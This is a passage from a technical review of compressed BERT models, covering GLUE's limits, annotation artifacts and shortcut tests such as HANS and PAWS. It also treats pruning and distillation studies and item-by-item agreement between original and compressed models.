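The shuffled model is therefore a control for weakened knowledge of word order. The model without position signals is closer to a true bag of words, and it loses 14.5 points on the six tasks, a drop that researchers would notice in any compression study. Some of that loss may come from poorer pre-training in general, because a network that can't distinguish positions also learns less from its training text. GLUE seems able to detect a complete loss of word-order knowledge but not a severe partial one.

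Ravishankar and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on tasks outside GLUE. On COPA and MultiRC, two tasks from SuperGLUE, the shuffled model scored an average of only 1.75 points below the normal one. The average gap on the other tasks was 8.1 points. The largest gap was on ReCoRD, a reading test, where F1 fell from 73.5 to 61.1. On WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles with two possible answers, accuracy fell from 62.9 to 55.7, so the shuffled model's margin above the 50% chance level was 44% of the normal model's.

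Such puzzles are hard to solve without word order. In "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", the order shows who did the explaining. ReCoRD and WinoGrande were also filtered to remove items that simple cues could solve, which may be another reason for the larger gaps. The reply therefore makes a good case that word order matters, but it also gives more reason to doubt GLUE as a test of it.

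### Good, random and bad parts of BERT

Prasanna and colleagues removed parts of the network instead of changing the text. They fine-tuned BERT-base on each GLUE task, then pruned it for as long as it kept at least 90% of its development score. In one version, they deleted single weights, 10% at a time, starting with the smallest. In the other, structured version, they removed whole attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks (the part of each layer that processes every word separately).

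To choose which heads and blocks to remove, they imagined a switch ξ, set to 1, that multiplies the output of each one. The importance of a head or block is the average of

|∂L/∂ξ|,

where L is the model's error on an example. If turning the switch slightly would barely change the error, the part is a candidate for removal.

The "good" subnetwork is made up of the parts that survived pruning. A "random" subnetwork is the same size but drawn at random from the whole model. A "bad" subnetwork contains the parts that were pruned, plus enough randomly chosen survivors to reach the same size. Prasanna and colleagues reset each subnetwork to its pre-trained weights and fine-tuned it again with five seeds. The table gives the mean scores, multiplied by 100.

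| Task | Full BERT | Good, structured | Random, structured | Bad, structured | Good, single weights | Random, single weights | Bad, single weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 56 | 50 | 42 | 41 | 54 | 16 | 2 |
| SST-2 | 93 | 87 | 89 | 86 | 92 | 83 | 82 |
| MRPC | 84 | 77 | 68 | 68 | 84 | 70 | 68 |
| STS-B | 89 | 75 | 79 | 61 | 88 | 24 | 8 |
| QQP | 91 | 89 | 88 | 82 | 91 | 86 | 78 |
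| MNLI | 84 | 80 | 79 | 80 | 84 | 76 | 62 |
| QNLI | 92 | 89 | 84 | 77 | 91 | 81 | 61 |
| RTE | 63 | 58 | 56 | 59 | 61 | 56 | 49 |
| Average without WNLI | 82 | 76 | 73 | 69 | 81 | 62 | 51 |

In the main comparison, which includes WNLI, the "bad" structured subnetwork averages 67 on GLUE, compared with 68 for the older ELMo model and 42 for the majority-class baseline. On MNLI, the parts that pruning removed did as well after retraining as the parts it kept.

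The bad subnetworks are not quite as bad as their name suggests, because most subnetworks contain more than half of the model, so a bad one has to include some good parts. If the good subnetwork is 60% of the model, only 40% is left over, so a bad subnetwork of the same size must take a third of its parts from the good one. On MRPC, though, the bad subnetwork scores 68, which is only the majority-class baseline.

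The pruning method also matters a great deal. When individual weights are pruned, a bad subnetwork averages 51, about the same as a randomly pruned BERT without pre-training (52). The claim in the paper's title, that all tickets are winning, holds only for structured pruning.

If the good subnetworks succeeded because they contained particular linguistic knowledge, roughly the same heads should survive each time. They didn't. Prasanna and colleagues compared the surviving heads across the five seeds using Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and got values between 0.15 and 0.32. They also looked at the heads that survived with every seed. These were no more likely than others to attend to words in the varied patterns that might carry linguistic information. (The correlation was about 0.02.)

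Prasanna and colleagues think the most likely explanation for the instability is that GLUE is fairly easy and a large enough network can learn it without much linguistic knowledge. Another possibility is that BERT stores the same knowledge in many places, and which copy survives pruning depends on chance. That would also explain why random subnetworks do nearly as well as good ones under structured pruning. The instability strongly suggests that GLUE performance doesn't depend on a fixed set of linguistic heads, but it is only weak evidence that BERT lacks linguistic knowledge. Either way, two compressed models with the same GLUE score may have kept quite different parts of the original.

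### Cues in the inference data

Some GLUE labels are partly predictable without doing the task. To build MNLI, researchers showed crowdworkers a sentence and asked them to write three more: one that follows from it, one that might be true and one that contradicts it. Many workers used shortcuts. They replaced something specific with something vaguer to write a sentence that follows, added a reason or purpose to write one that might be true, and added a negation to write a contradiction.

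Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple word-counting classifier on only the second sentence of each pair. It got 53.9% of the MNLI test right, while always choosing the most common label gets 35.4%. BERT-base scores 84.6%, so the classifier has a raw retention of 64% and an above-chance retention of 38% without reading the first sentence.

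Subtracting the majority-class baseline corrects for unequal label frequencies but not for cues like these. Subtracting the 53.9% instead lowers DistilBERT's above-chance retention on MNLI from 95% to 92%. The change is small because DistilBERT's score is close to BERT's, but it would be larger for a heavily compressed model.

Gururangan and colleagues then split the test pairs into "easy" ones, which their classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three models from before BERT scored 87.6% on the easy pairs and 64.1% on the hard ones. They conclude that such models rely heavily on the cues. But 64.1% is far above chance, so the model must also have compared the two sentences. Deleting the easy pairs from the training data wouldn't solve the problem, because it would create new cues. For example, if every contradiction containing "no" were removed, "no" would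 become a sign of the other labels.

BERT can also predict labels from other kinds of incomplete input. *NLI Data Sanity Check* (2021) removed all the nouns, or all the verbs, from MNLI's development sentences. Many pairs became almost unintelligible, but BERT still predicted their labels with fairly high accuracy. GLUE's diagnostic set, which passed a similar check using only the second sentences, is much less open to this problem. Determining whether compressed models rely on shortcuts more than their originals do requires separate tests on unfamiliar data.

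### Passing the human baseline

If GLUE required human-like understanding, models that outscore people on it should have that understanding. To get the human average of 87.1, Nangia and Bowman sampled up to 500 test examples per task, gave each to five crowdworkers and took the majority answer. Wang and colleagues report in the paper that introduced SuperGLUE that the best model's average had reached 88.4 by early July 2019. On GLUE's diagnostic set, which was designed to examine understanding, models scored 42 at that time, compared with 80 for human experts, and they did no better than chance on some phenomena.

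The human score is also lower than it could be. BERT-large beat the crowdworkers on MRPC, QQP and QNLI, but Nangia and Bowman had trouble writing short instructions that matched QQP's labels. BERT could learn the labeling from the training data. On examples where all five workers agreed, which excludes many unclear ones, people averaged 93.7 and BERT-large averaged 83.5.

The effect of training data is especially clear on the two inference tasks, MNLI and RTE. The crowdworkers scored 92.0 on MNLI and 93.6 on RTE, so the tasks are about equally hard for people. BERT-large scored 86.7 on MNLI but only 70.1 on RTE, which has less than a hundredth as much training data. When Nangia and Bowman gave it 500 training examples for each task, it scored 61.8 on MNLI and 61.5 on RTE. Much of a high MNLI score therefore seems to come from training on MNLI examples.

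*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, 2023) reports that the human baseline had by then fallen to 23rd place on the GLUE leaderboard. It argues that such rankings are unfair to people. On RTE, for example, the crowdworkers answered 500 of the 3,000 test questions, while models answer all of them. Wrong or ambiguous labels also lower human scores, while a model can learn the patterns behind them from the training data.

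Saturation on GLUE means that a model can score above the human baseline without understanding English as well as people do. If a compressed version of that model keeps 99% of the score, the benchmark doesn't show how much of the retained performance comes from understanding.

### What a GLUE score can rule out

GLUE scores are still informative, because the best ones require pre-training. RoBERTa averages 87.7 on the six tasks with pre-training and 69.1 without it. Even Prasanna and colleagues' "bad" structured subnetwork scored 15 points higher than a randomly pruned network without pre-training. A compressed model that scores within a few points of its original must therefore rely on more than its architecture and the task's training data.

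CoLA also depends on word order. Pham and colleagues' models called almost all the shuffled sentences unacceptable, which was usually the right answer. Noticing that a sentence is scrambled is easier than spotting a subtle grammatical error, but a compressed model that keeps its CoLA score must still be sensitive to word order. So the 91% of BERT's CoLA score that DistilBERT keeps is better evidence of retained grammar than the 98% it keeps on SST-2.

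A large fall in score is informative because GLUE is easy. If keywords, word overlap and label cues are enough to answer many of the items, a model that fails has lost the ability to use even those. Gordon and colleagues' BERT with 90% of its weights removed is a clear example. The main alternative explanation for such a fall is a failed fine-tuning run.

So a high GLUE average can show that a compressed model hasn't fallen to the level of a model without pre-training or position signals. But the shuffled model kept 91% of its above-chance score on six GLUE tasks and only 22% on verb agreement, and a high average can't rule out a similar loss in a compressed model. It also can't establish that a compressed model reaches its answers by understanding the sentences, because the original model may not do so either.

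## Tests of compressed models on unfamiliar data

A model that relies on shortcuts can keep its GLUE score when compressed, because GLUE's training and test data mostly contain the same shortcuts. To see what else the model has kept, researchers test it on text from other sources or on sentences where the shortcuts give wrong answers. Sanh and colleagues report that DistilBERT keeps 97% of BERT-base's GLUE score, and it also scores close to BERT-base on most text from other sources. But on HANS, a test designed to make shortcuts fail, it scores barely higher than a program that always gives the same answer.

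### Test sets that defeat shortcuts

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to find out how models trained on MNLI reach their answers. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", and a model can get this right by checking only that every word of the second sentence occurs in the first. But a model that uses this shortcut would also wrongly label "The actor was paid by the judge" as implying "The actor paid the judge".

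In MNLI's training data, 2,419 pairs have a second sentence whose words all occur in the first. The second sentence follows from the first in 2,158 of them, so the shortcut of answering "follows" is right 89% of the time.

HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs, 1,000 from each of 30 templates. Some test two narrower shortcuts. One is to assume that the first sentence implies any unbroken string of words in it, but "The doctor near the actor danced" doesn't imply "The actor danced". The other is to assume that the first sentence implies any complete clause in it, but "If the artist slept, the actor ran" doesn't imply "The artist slept". The first sentence implies the second in exactly half of the pairs, so a model that always uses the shortcuts scores 50%.

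PAWS is the equivalent test for QQP. It includes pairs such as "How is Perth better than Melbourne?" and "How is Melbourne better than Perth?", and has a Quora version and a Wikipedia version. FEVER is a fact-checking dataset outside GLUE, in which the model decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't settle it. Models can often guess the answer from the claim alone, and two "symmetric" versions of FEVER test whether they do.

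### Pruned and distilled versions of BERT

In *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*, Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT-base and its compressed versions on MNLI, FEVER and QQP, then tested them on these special sets. They pruned the smallest weights during fine-tuning and trained every model for five passes through the data. The table gives accuracy averaged over three runs.

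| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS Quora | PAWS Wikipedia | FEVER | Symmetric FEVER 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 84.2 | 59.8 | 90.9 | 34.7 | 48.9 | 86.2 | 58.9, 64.5 |
| 20% sparsity | 84.4 | 55.5 | 90.7 | 33.5 | 47.2 | 86.5 | 57.0, 64.6 |
| 40% sparsity | 84.0 | 54.7 | 90.5 | 32.4 | 46.6 | 86.4 | 57.2, 64.0 |
| 60% sparsity | 83.4 | 52.8 | 90.2 | 31.8 | 45.9 | 86.3 | 56.9, 63.3 |
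| 70% sparsity | 81.8 | 52.2 | 89.5 | 30.7 | 45.4 | 85.9 | 56.6, 63.3 |
| DistilBERT | 82.3 | 51.2 | 89.9 | 34.6 | 48.1 | 84.5 | 51.9, 60.4 |
| MiniLM | 83.1 | 51.4 | 89.9 | 31.0 | 46.8 | 84.2 | 53.4, 60.7 |
| First six layers of BERT | 80.8 | 51.6 | 90.0 | 32.4 | 46.0 | 84.4 | 52.6, 60.4 |
| Six layers, pre-trained from scratch | 81.6 | 52.2 | 90.0 | 33.9 | 46.4 | 85.8 | 54.7, 62.6 |

At 60% sparsity, accuracy falls by 0.8 points on MNLI and by 7.0 points on HANS, where chance accuracy is 50%. The sparse model keeps 98% of the uncompressed model's above-chance accuracy on MNLI but only 29% on HANS. DistilBERT keeps 96% on MNLI and 12% on HANS.

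Overall HANS scores understate the change because the shortcuts give the right answer on half of the pairs. BERT typically gets about 98% of that half right. If the same is true of every model in the table, BERT-base gets about 22% of the other half right, the model with 60% sparsity 8%, and DistilBERT 4%. BERT-base therefore also follows the shortcuts on most of the other half, and the compressed models have lost most of its limited ability to avoid them.

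PAWS is an even harder test for these models. Always answering "duplicate" gets 28.2% on the Quora version and 44.2% on the Wikipedia version, and BERT-base scores only slightly higher. Pruning brings its scores even closer to those baselines. But DistilBERT scores only 0.1 and 0.8 points below BERT-base, so it doesn't lose as much on every shortcut as it does on HANS.

DistilBERT loses 7.0 and 4.1 points on the two symmetric FEVER sets, compared with 1.7 on ordinary FEVER. Its score of 51.9 on the first symmetric set is no better than always answering "supports", which gets 52.9. The pruned models lose at most 2.3 points on the symmetric sets, which could be chance because each set has only about 710 items.

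Du and colleagues also made three versions of BERT with 28 of its 144 attention heads removed. Accuracy on MNLI stayed between 84.0 and 84.2, but HANS scores fell to between 53.7 and 55.5.

### The relative-bias ratio

To compare models whose ordinary accuracy differs, Du and colleagues first calculate how far accuracy drops on the unfamiliar data:

gap = (ordinary accuracy − unfamiliar accuracy) / ordinary accuracy.

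The relative bias is the compressed model's gap divided by BERT-base's. On MNLI and HANS, BERT-base's gap is (84.2 − 59.8)/84.2 = 0.290. The compressed model's gap at 60% sparsity is (83.4 − 52.8)/83.4 = 0.367, so its relative bias is 0.367/0.290, or 1.266 before rounding. A value above 1 means the compressed model's accuracy drops by a larger fraction than BERT-base's.

Relative bias can improve as a model gets worse. From 60% to 70% sparsity, it improves from 1.266 to 1.249 although both accuracies drop, because the HANS score is already close to 50% and has little room to fall. A program that always answers "follows" gets 35.4% on MNLI and 50% on HANS, for a relative bias of about −1.4, a far better score than BERT's. The measure is therefore useful only for comparing models with nearly equal ordinary accuracy, and for those the HANS scores alone are clearer.

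### Easy and hard MNLI items

Shortcuts may also explain which MNLI items a pruned model gets wrong. Du and colleagues used a split of the development set made by Gururangan and colleagues, which has 5,488 easy items that a classifier can get right from the second sentence alone and 4,302 hard ones. At 40% sparsity, the pruned model gets 91.0% of the easy items and 74.9% of the hard ones right, a gap of 16.1 points. At 85% sparsity, the gap is 22.7 points.

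Du and colleagues conclude that compressed models overfit the easy items. The widening gap fits that explanation, but almost any weakened model would probably lose more on difficult items than on easy ones. Du and colleagues stopped their main experiment at 70% sparsity because training became unstable beyond it, so the 85% result comes from a model that had trouble learning MNLI.

### Random variation on HANS

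HANS scores depend heavily on the random seed. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times, changing only the seed. MNLI accuracy stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, but accuracy on HANS pairs that swap the subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", ranged from 0% to 66%.

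The overall HANS score varies less, because it averages six equal groups of pairs. For the three groups where the shortcuts work, the standard deviations are 1, 0 and 1 points. For the three where they fail, they are 12, 2 and 4. If the groups vary independently, the standard deviation of the overall score is

√(1² + 0² + 1² + 12² + 2² + 4²) / 6 ≈ 2.1 points.

If the last three groups rise and fall together, it is about 3 points. A difference between two three-run averages then has a margin of error of roughly 3.4 to 4.8 points.

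The losses of 7.0 points at 60% sparsity and 8.6 for DistilBERT are larger than that, but the 4.3-point loss at 20% sparsity could be chance. All these comparisons use the same three BERT-base runs, so one lucky run would exaggerate every loss. The 100 BERTs average about 56.7 on HANS, 3.1 points below Du and colleagues' BERT-base. With 56.7 as the baseline, the loss at 60% sparsity would be 3.9 points. However, those 100 models were trained for three passes through the data instead of five, and more training tends to raise HANS scores, so some of the 3.1-point gap may come from the difference in training rather than luck.

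### How much size explains

The six-layer model pre-trained from scratch scores 52.2 on HANS, one point above DistilBERT. Its loss is therefore 7.6 points, compared with DistilBERT's 8.6, even though it was not distilled from BERT. The one-point difference is well within the noise.

Du and colleagues argue that compression itself contributes significantly, partly because this undistilled model has a lower relative bias than DistilBERT and MiniLM. The undistilled model also scores 2 to 3 points higher than DistilBERT on symmetric FEVER, but those test sets are small. On HANS, there is no good evidence that distillation does any harm beyond that of reducing the model to six layers. Distillation does not pass on the little that BERT-base had learned about when the shortcuts give wrong answers.

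The number of weights doesn't explain the losses well, though. BERT with 40% of its weights pruned has about as many parameters as DistilBERT by Du and colleagues' count, but it keeps all 12 layers and scores 54.7. The 28 attention heads they removed hold only 5% of the model's weights, about 5.5 million, but HANS scores still fell by 4 to 6 points. Depth and which parts are removed seem to matter more.

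Small networks can also do much better on HANS than these. In *A Win-win Deal*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2022) used HANS training examples to help choose which weights of a fine-tuned BERT to keep. With 20% to 70% of the weights removed, the model got nearly 100% on the HANS test. This shows that a pruned BERT has enough capacity for the task, but not that it has a general grasp of grammar, because the test pairs come from the same templates as the training pairs.

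### Why pruning keeps the shortcuts

In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) looked for the parts of BERT that handle cases where simple heuristics fail. They froze the weights of one BERT model fine-tuned on MNLI and pruned its attention heads with 12 different seeds. At 50% sparsity, all 12 pruned models stayed within 3% of the full model on MNLI. On pairs like "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The actor ran", their accuracy ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%, compared with 33.0% for the full model.

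Different versions also kept different abilities. One scored 41.4% on subject–object swaps and 18.0% on the "if" sentences, while another scored 19.5% on the swaps and 50.2% on the "if" sentences. At 70% sparsity, MNLI accuracy was still 74–76%, but nearly every version failed completely on the pairs where the shortcuts give the wrong answer.

Nine heads survived in every pruned version. Four of them link words that occur in both sentences, which a model must do to measure word overlap. During fine-tuning, the number of heads needed to match the full model's MNLI accuracy hardly changed, while the number needed to match its HANS accuracy grew. BERT seems to learn the word-overlap shortcut first and then use additional heads to correct it. Pruning BERT to preserve its MNLI answers does little to protect those additional heads.

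Deleting the shortcut heads doesn't help, because the correcting heads depend on them. When Bhaskar and colleagues switched off three of the nine shortcut heads, MNLI accuracy fell from 83.3% to 80.4%, while accuracy on subject–object swaps fell from 86.7% to 3.6%. They didn't retrain the weights after pruning, so the experiment can't show how much a pruned model could relearn.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), a study of how compression tolerance depends on model scale, describes a related effect. The harm from damaging some attention heads depends partly on how the rest of the network responds, and pruning can also remove the parts that would have helped repair the damage.

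### Softening the answers to easy examples

Du and colleagues propose a remedy that makes the compressed model less confident about easy training examples. They first prune BERT to five levels, from 20% to 85% sparsity, and record each model's error on every example. An example counts as hard if its error varies a lot across the five models. The resulting labels match Gururangan and colleagues' easy/hard split on 82.8% of MNLI development items.

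They then train the compressed model mainly to match the full model's probabilities, after softening them with

sⱼ = pⱼᵈ / Σ pₖᵈ,

where pⱼ is the full model's probability for label j. The exponent d is 1 for the hardest example, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, and falls to 0.5 for the easiest example on MNLI. At d = 0.5, probabilities of 0.81, 0.16 and 0.03 become 0.61, 0.27 and 0.12.

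| Model and training | MNLI | HANS | Easy items | Hard items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% sparsity, ordinary | 84.0 | 54.7 | 91.0 | 74.9 |
| 40% sparsity, softened | 84.2 | 58.6 | 90.3 | 75.9 |
| MiniLM, ordinary | 83.1 | 51.4 | 90.9 | 73.2 |
| MiniLM, softened | 83.7 | 57.8 | 90.6 | 74.9 |

MiniLM gains 6.4 points on HANS at the same size, which is more evidence that size alone doesn't determine the score. Some of the gain comes from distillation during fine-tuning, which raises MiniLM's score to 53.7 without softening. On symmetric FEVER, the softened model at 40% sparsity scores 61.9 and 66.4, better than BERT-base.

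Even so, both compressed models remain below BERT-base's 59.8 on HANS, so they still follow the shortcuts most of the time. Du and colleagues also don't report results for a full BERT-base trained with the softened answers. That model might have improved as much as the compressed ones did, in which case compression would still lower the score by the same amount.

### Pruning without a loss of robustness

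Liu and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Du and colleagues. They pruned up to 70% of the weights in BERT's layers while keeping at least 95% of its accuracy on ordinary test data, and standard pruning slightly improved its scores on HANS and PAWS. They suggest that pruning may remove weights that encode the shortcuts.

Training time is another possible explanation. In their MNLI experiments, full BERT was trained for three passes through the data, and the pruning stage added five more. Du and colleagues gave all their models the same five passes. Bhaskar and colleagues found that accuracy on HANS keeps rising long after MNLI accuracy has levelled off, so extra training alone could produce a small gain.

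Liu and colleagues got larger gains by training the main model to rely less on shortcuts. They first fitted a simple classifier to word-overlap features, then combined its probabilities with the main model's during training. When overlap gives the right answer, the combined error is small, so the main model learns less from that example than from ones where overlap is misleading.

| Model and training | MNLI | HANS |
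|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, ordinary | 87.1 | 68.3 |
| RoBERTa-base, against shortcuts | 86.6 | 76.2 |
| RoBERTa-base, 50% pruned against shortcuts | 85.4 | 75.2 |
| BERT-large, ordinary | 86.8 | 69.4 |
| BERT-large, against shortcuts | 86.3 | 76.3 |
| BERT-large, 50% pruned against shortcuts | 85.5 | 75.4 |

The pruned RoBERTa beats the ordinary full model by almost 7 points on HANS. It scores 1 point lower on HANS and 1.2 lower on MNLI than a full model trained against shortcuts, so the new training method produced the gain and pruning preserved nearly all of it. The pruned model keeps 96% of that full model's above-chance accuracy on HANS, compared with 29% for Du and colleagues' BERT at 60% sparsity. This is good evidence that compression doesn't have to destroy robustness, at least for a shortcut that researchers know about and can train against. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously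 Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) makes a similar case for image models, where a large learning rate produces the robustness.

Compressed models sometimes score higher on unfamiliar data because they have become worse at the task. Between 70% and 90% sparsity, some of Liu and colleagues' PAWS scores rose while accuracy on QQP fell sharply. Random guessing beats a model that follows the overlap shortcut on PAWS, so a model's score can rise as its predictions become more random. Liu and colleagues advise accepting a gain on unfamiliar data only if ordinary performance hasn't dropped much.

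### Ordinary text from other sources

HANS and PAWS are deliberately tricky, as are the word-substitution attacks that *Beyond Preserved Accuracy* (2021) ran on compressed BERTs. *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested a milder change by fine-tuning models on eight GLUE tasks and testing them mostly on existing datasets with the same kinds of labels. The retention column is calculated from the *GLUE-X* scores.

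| GLUE task | Test data | BERT-base | DistilBERT | Raw retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | IMDB, Yelp, Amazon and Flipkart reviews | 89.4 | 87.1 | 97% |
| MNLI | other MNLI genres, SNLI, SICK | 70.9 | 70.3 | 99% |
| QNLI | NewsQA | 78.3 | 74.3 | 95% |
| RTE | SciTail, HANS | 59.5 | 58.8 | 99% |
| MRPC | QQP, Twitter | 61.8 | 61.6 | 100% |
| QQP | MRPC, Twitter | 67.5 | 65.0 | 96% |
| STS-B | SICK | 67.7 | 66.2 | 98% |
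| CoLA | a new grammar test | 17.7 | 12.4 | 70% |
| Average | | 64.1 | 61.9 | 97% |

On GLUE itself, BERT-base averages 82.1 and DistilBERT averages 80.2. Both models score much lower on the unfamiliar data, but DistilBERT still keeps 97% of BERT-base's raw score, compared with 98% on GLUE.

The exception is CoLA, where DistilBERT keeps 91% of BERT-base's score on familiar data, according to Sanh and colleagues' results, but 70% on the new grammar test. That test has about 304,000 sentences, so sampling error is negligible, though differences between training runs may still matter. Pruning also lowers scores most on CoLA, which seems to be the task where DistilBERT's knowledge transfers worst.

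The MNLI result can be consistent with HANS, where DistilBERT keeps only 12% of BERT-base's above-chance score, because the old shortcuts may still work on text from a new source. Crowdworkers also wrote the second sentences in SNLI, and McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen expect the word-overlap shortcut to work on any inference dataset made that way. DistilBERT can therefore do well on SNLI without handling the cases that HANS tests.

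GLUE-X also shows that small models can do better than DistilBERT on unfamiliar data. ALBERT-base and ELECTRA-small, which have about 12 and 13 million parameters, average 65.3 and 65.1, higher than DistilBERT and slightly higher than BERT-base. Yang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model's design can matter more than its size.

### Quantized and more recent models

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2024) tested quantization, which Du and colleagues didn't, in *Evaluating the Generalization Ability of Quantized LLMs*. They ran LLaMA2-7B, a generative model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, on 26 datasets, including several from GLUE, without fine-tuning it on each task. With 3 or 4 bits per weight, the model scored close to its full-precision version on most of them. At 2 bits, one common quantization method did much worse. Without worked examples, its accuracy on science questions fell from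 91% at 4 bits to 51% at 2 bits.

Scores on inference tasks appeared to fall least, but that may be because the model did so poorly on them that its scores had little room to fall. In a second set of tests, the 3- and 4-bit models often scored close to 0 on inference without worked examples. With three examples, they mostly scored between 30% and 45%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing among three labels.

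In that second set of tests, data could also be "unfamiliar" in a narrower sense. Quantization methods use a small sample of text to decide how to round the weights, and the benchmark varied whether this sample came from the same dataset as the test. A matching sample often didn't give the best result. The benchmark results therefore suggest that moderate quantization is fairly safe on ordinary tests, but they provide little evidence about shortcuts.

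Two studies outside GLUE found that compression sometimes helps. In *Smaller = Weaker?* (2025), quantized models that write code resisted altered prompts better than their originals in 59.72% of the experiments. Some alterations were as small as changing "python" to "Python". The advantage is modest, since about half of the experiments would favour each side if quantization made no difference.

Awobade, Oduwole and Kolawole (2024), in *What Happens When Small Is Made Smaller?*, pruned AfriBERTa, a model trained on African languages, and tested how well the pruned model found names in unfamiliar data. For many languages, including Swahili, it matched or beat the unpruned model up to about 60% sparsity. For others, pruning brought little benefit. They fine-tuned the pruned models on the new data before testing, so the scores include the effect of relearning, which Du and colleagues' HANS test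 did not allow.

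## Item-by-item comparison of original and compressed models

DistilBERT scores 2.1 points lower than BERT-base on MNLI (82.4% versus 84.5%), but the two models give different answers to 11.1% of the items. These figures come from *Beyond Preserved Accuracy*, in which Xu, Zhou and colleagues compared nine compressed versions of BERT with the original, item by item. More than half of the disagreements would probably occur without compression, because two copies of BERT fine-tuned on the same data also disagree on some items.

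### How similar scores hide different answers

Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, work out how little two accuracies reveal. If the original model gets a share A of the items right and the compressed model a share C, the share that both get right can be anything from

max(0, A + C − 1) to min(A, C).

For BERT-base and DistilBERT on MNLI, the range is 66.9% to 82.4%.

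Knowing the agreement narrows this range. Let r be the percentage of items that went from right to wrong, w the percentage that went from wrong to right, and x the percentage that went from one wrong label to another. With 11.1% of the answers changed and accuracy down by 2.1 points,

r + w + x = 11.1 and r − w = 2.1,

so r = (13.2 − x)/2 and w = (9.0 − x)/2. Since x can't be negative, DistilBERT lost at most 6.6% of the items and gained at most 4.5%. On the 9,796 test items from the same kinds of text as the training data, that is up to about 650 right answers lost and 440 gained. Both models are right on at least 77.9% of the items.

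SST-2 has only two labels, so when two models disagree on an item, exactly one of them is right. Xu, Zhou and colleagues distilled a six-layer model that scores 91.5% on SST-2, half a percentage point below the original, and disagrees with the original on 6.2% of the items. Only the original is therefore right on about 3.4% of all items, and only the distilled model on about 2.9%.

### Nine compressed BERTs

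For the MNLI comparison, Xu, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base and compared each compressed model with it over three runs. They call agreement between the two models' predicted labels "label loyalty". The last two columns show how similar the models' probabilities are and how many items each model still classifies correctly when a program swaps words to cause errors.

| Model | How it was made | Accuracy | Agreement | Probability loyalty | Accuracy under attack |
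|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | original | 84.5 | 100 | 100 | 8.1 |
| First six layers | cut from the original, then fine-tuned | 81.1 | 87.7 | 84.9 | 4.4 |
| Pure distillation | six layers trained to match the original's probabilities | 81.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 | 6.2 |
| BERT-PKD | distillation that also matches internal states | 81.3 | 88.9 | 89.0 | 6.4 |
| BERT-of-Theseus | smaller blocks gradually replace the original's layers | 81.8 | 88.1 | 82.5 | 8.3 |
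| DistilBERT | distilled before fine-tuning | 82.4 | 88.9 | 88.4 | 5.9 |
| TinyBERT, 6 layers | distilled before fine-tuning | 82.7 | 88.9 | 88.4 | 6.7 |
| Head pruning | 45% of attention heads removed | 80.9 | 87.8 | 85.5 | 9.1 |
| 8-bit, after training | weights rounded, no further training | 80.7 | 89.6 | 80.8 | 40.2 |
| 8-bit, during training | rounding simulated while fine-tuning | 83.4 | 89.7 | 88.2 | 6.8 |

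Accuracy is a poor predictor here of how often a compressed model agrees with the original. The model rounded to 8 bits after training has the lowest accuracy of the nine but almost the highest agreement. BERT-PKD, DistilBERT and TinyBERT all agree with the original on 88.9% of the items, although their accuracies differ by up to 1.4 points.

All nine compressed models still make many of the same mistakes as the original. If DistilBERT's errors were unrelated to BERT's, the two models would agree on only about 71% of the items.

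Distillation on the task itself raises agreement the most. When Xu, Zhou and colleagues trained the head-pruned model to match the original model's probabilities on MNLI, its agreement with the original rose from 87.8% to 93.3% and its accuracy rose to 84.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning raised agreement only to 89.1%. For the model rounded after training, agreement was 94.0% with distillation and 89.7% with fine-tuning.

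### How much BERT disagrees with itself

Running the same trained classifier twice doesn't normally change its answers. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) tested 158 text classifiers and got identical outputs whenever they repeated a run with the same hardware, software and batch. Training the model again does change some of its answers. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 BERTs on MNLI and found that pairs of models disagreed on 6.9% of the items on average, even though the best and worst accuracies were only 1.2 points apart.

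In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pre-trained BERT-base 25 times with different seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times per GLUE task. The table gives the share of answers on which two models differ.

| Task | Same pre-training, new fine-tuning | New pre-training and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2.9% | 4.4% |
| QQP | 5.0% | 5.9% |
| QNLI | 5.0% | 6.8% |
| MNLI | 6.4% | 9.9% |
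| MRPC | 8.3% | 9.6% |
| CoLA | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| RTE | 25.7% | 27.0% |
| HANS, pairs where the shortcuts fail | 11.7% | 18.1% |

DistilBERT's 11.1% disagreement rate on MNLI is 4 to 5 points higher than the rate between two fine-tunings of one pre-trained BERT. That comparison may exaggerate the effect of compression, because DistilBERT also had its own pre-training stage. Its rate is only about 1 point higher than the rate between BERTs that were pre-trained separately.

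A third estimate also suggests a small effect. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) put the difference between two fine-tunings of BERT-base at 8.5%. Judging by the variances they report, this figure counts only items that exactly one of the two models gets right, so the full disagreement would be higher. But their BERT-base averages about 81% on MNLI, and a weaker model probably has more answers that change from one fine-tuning to another.

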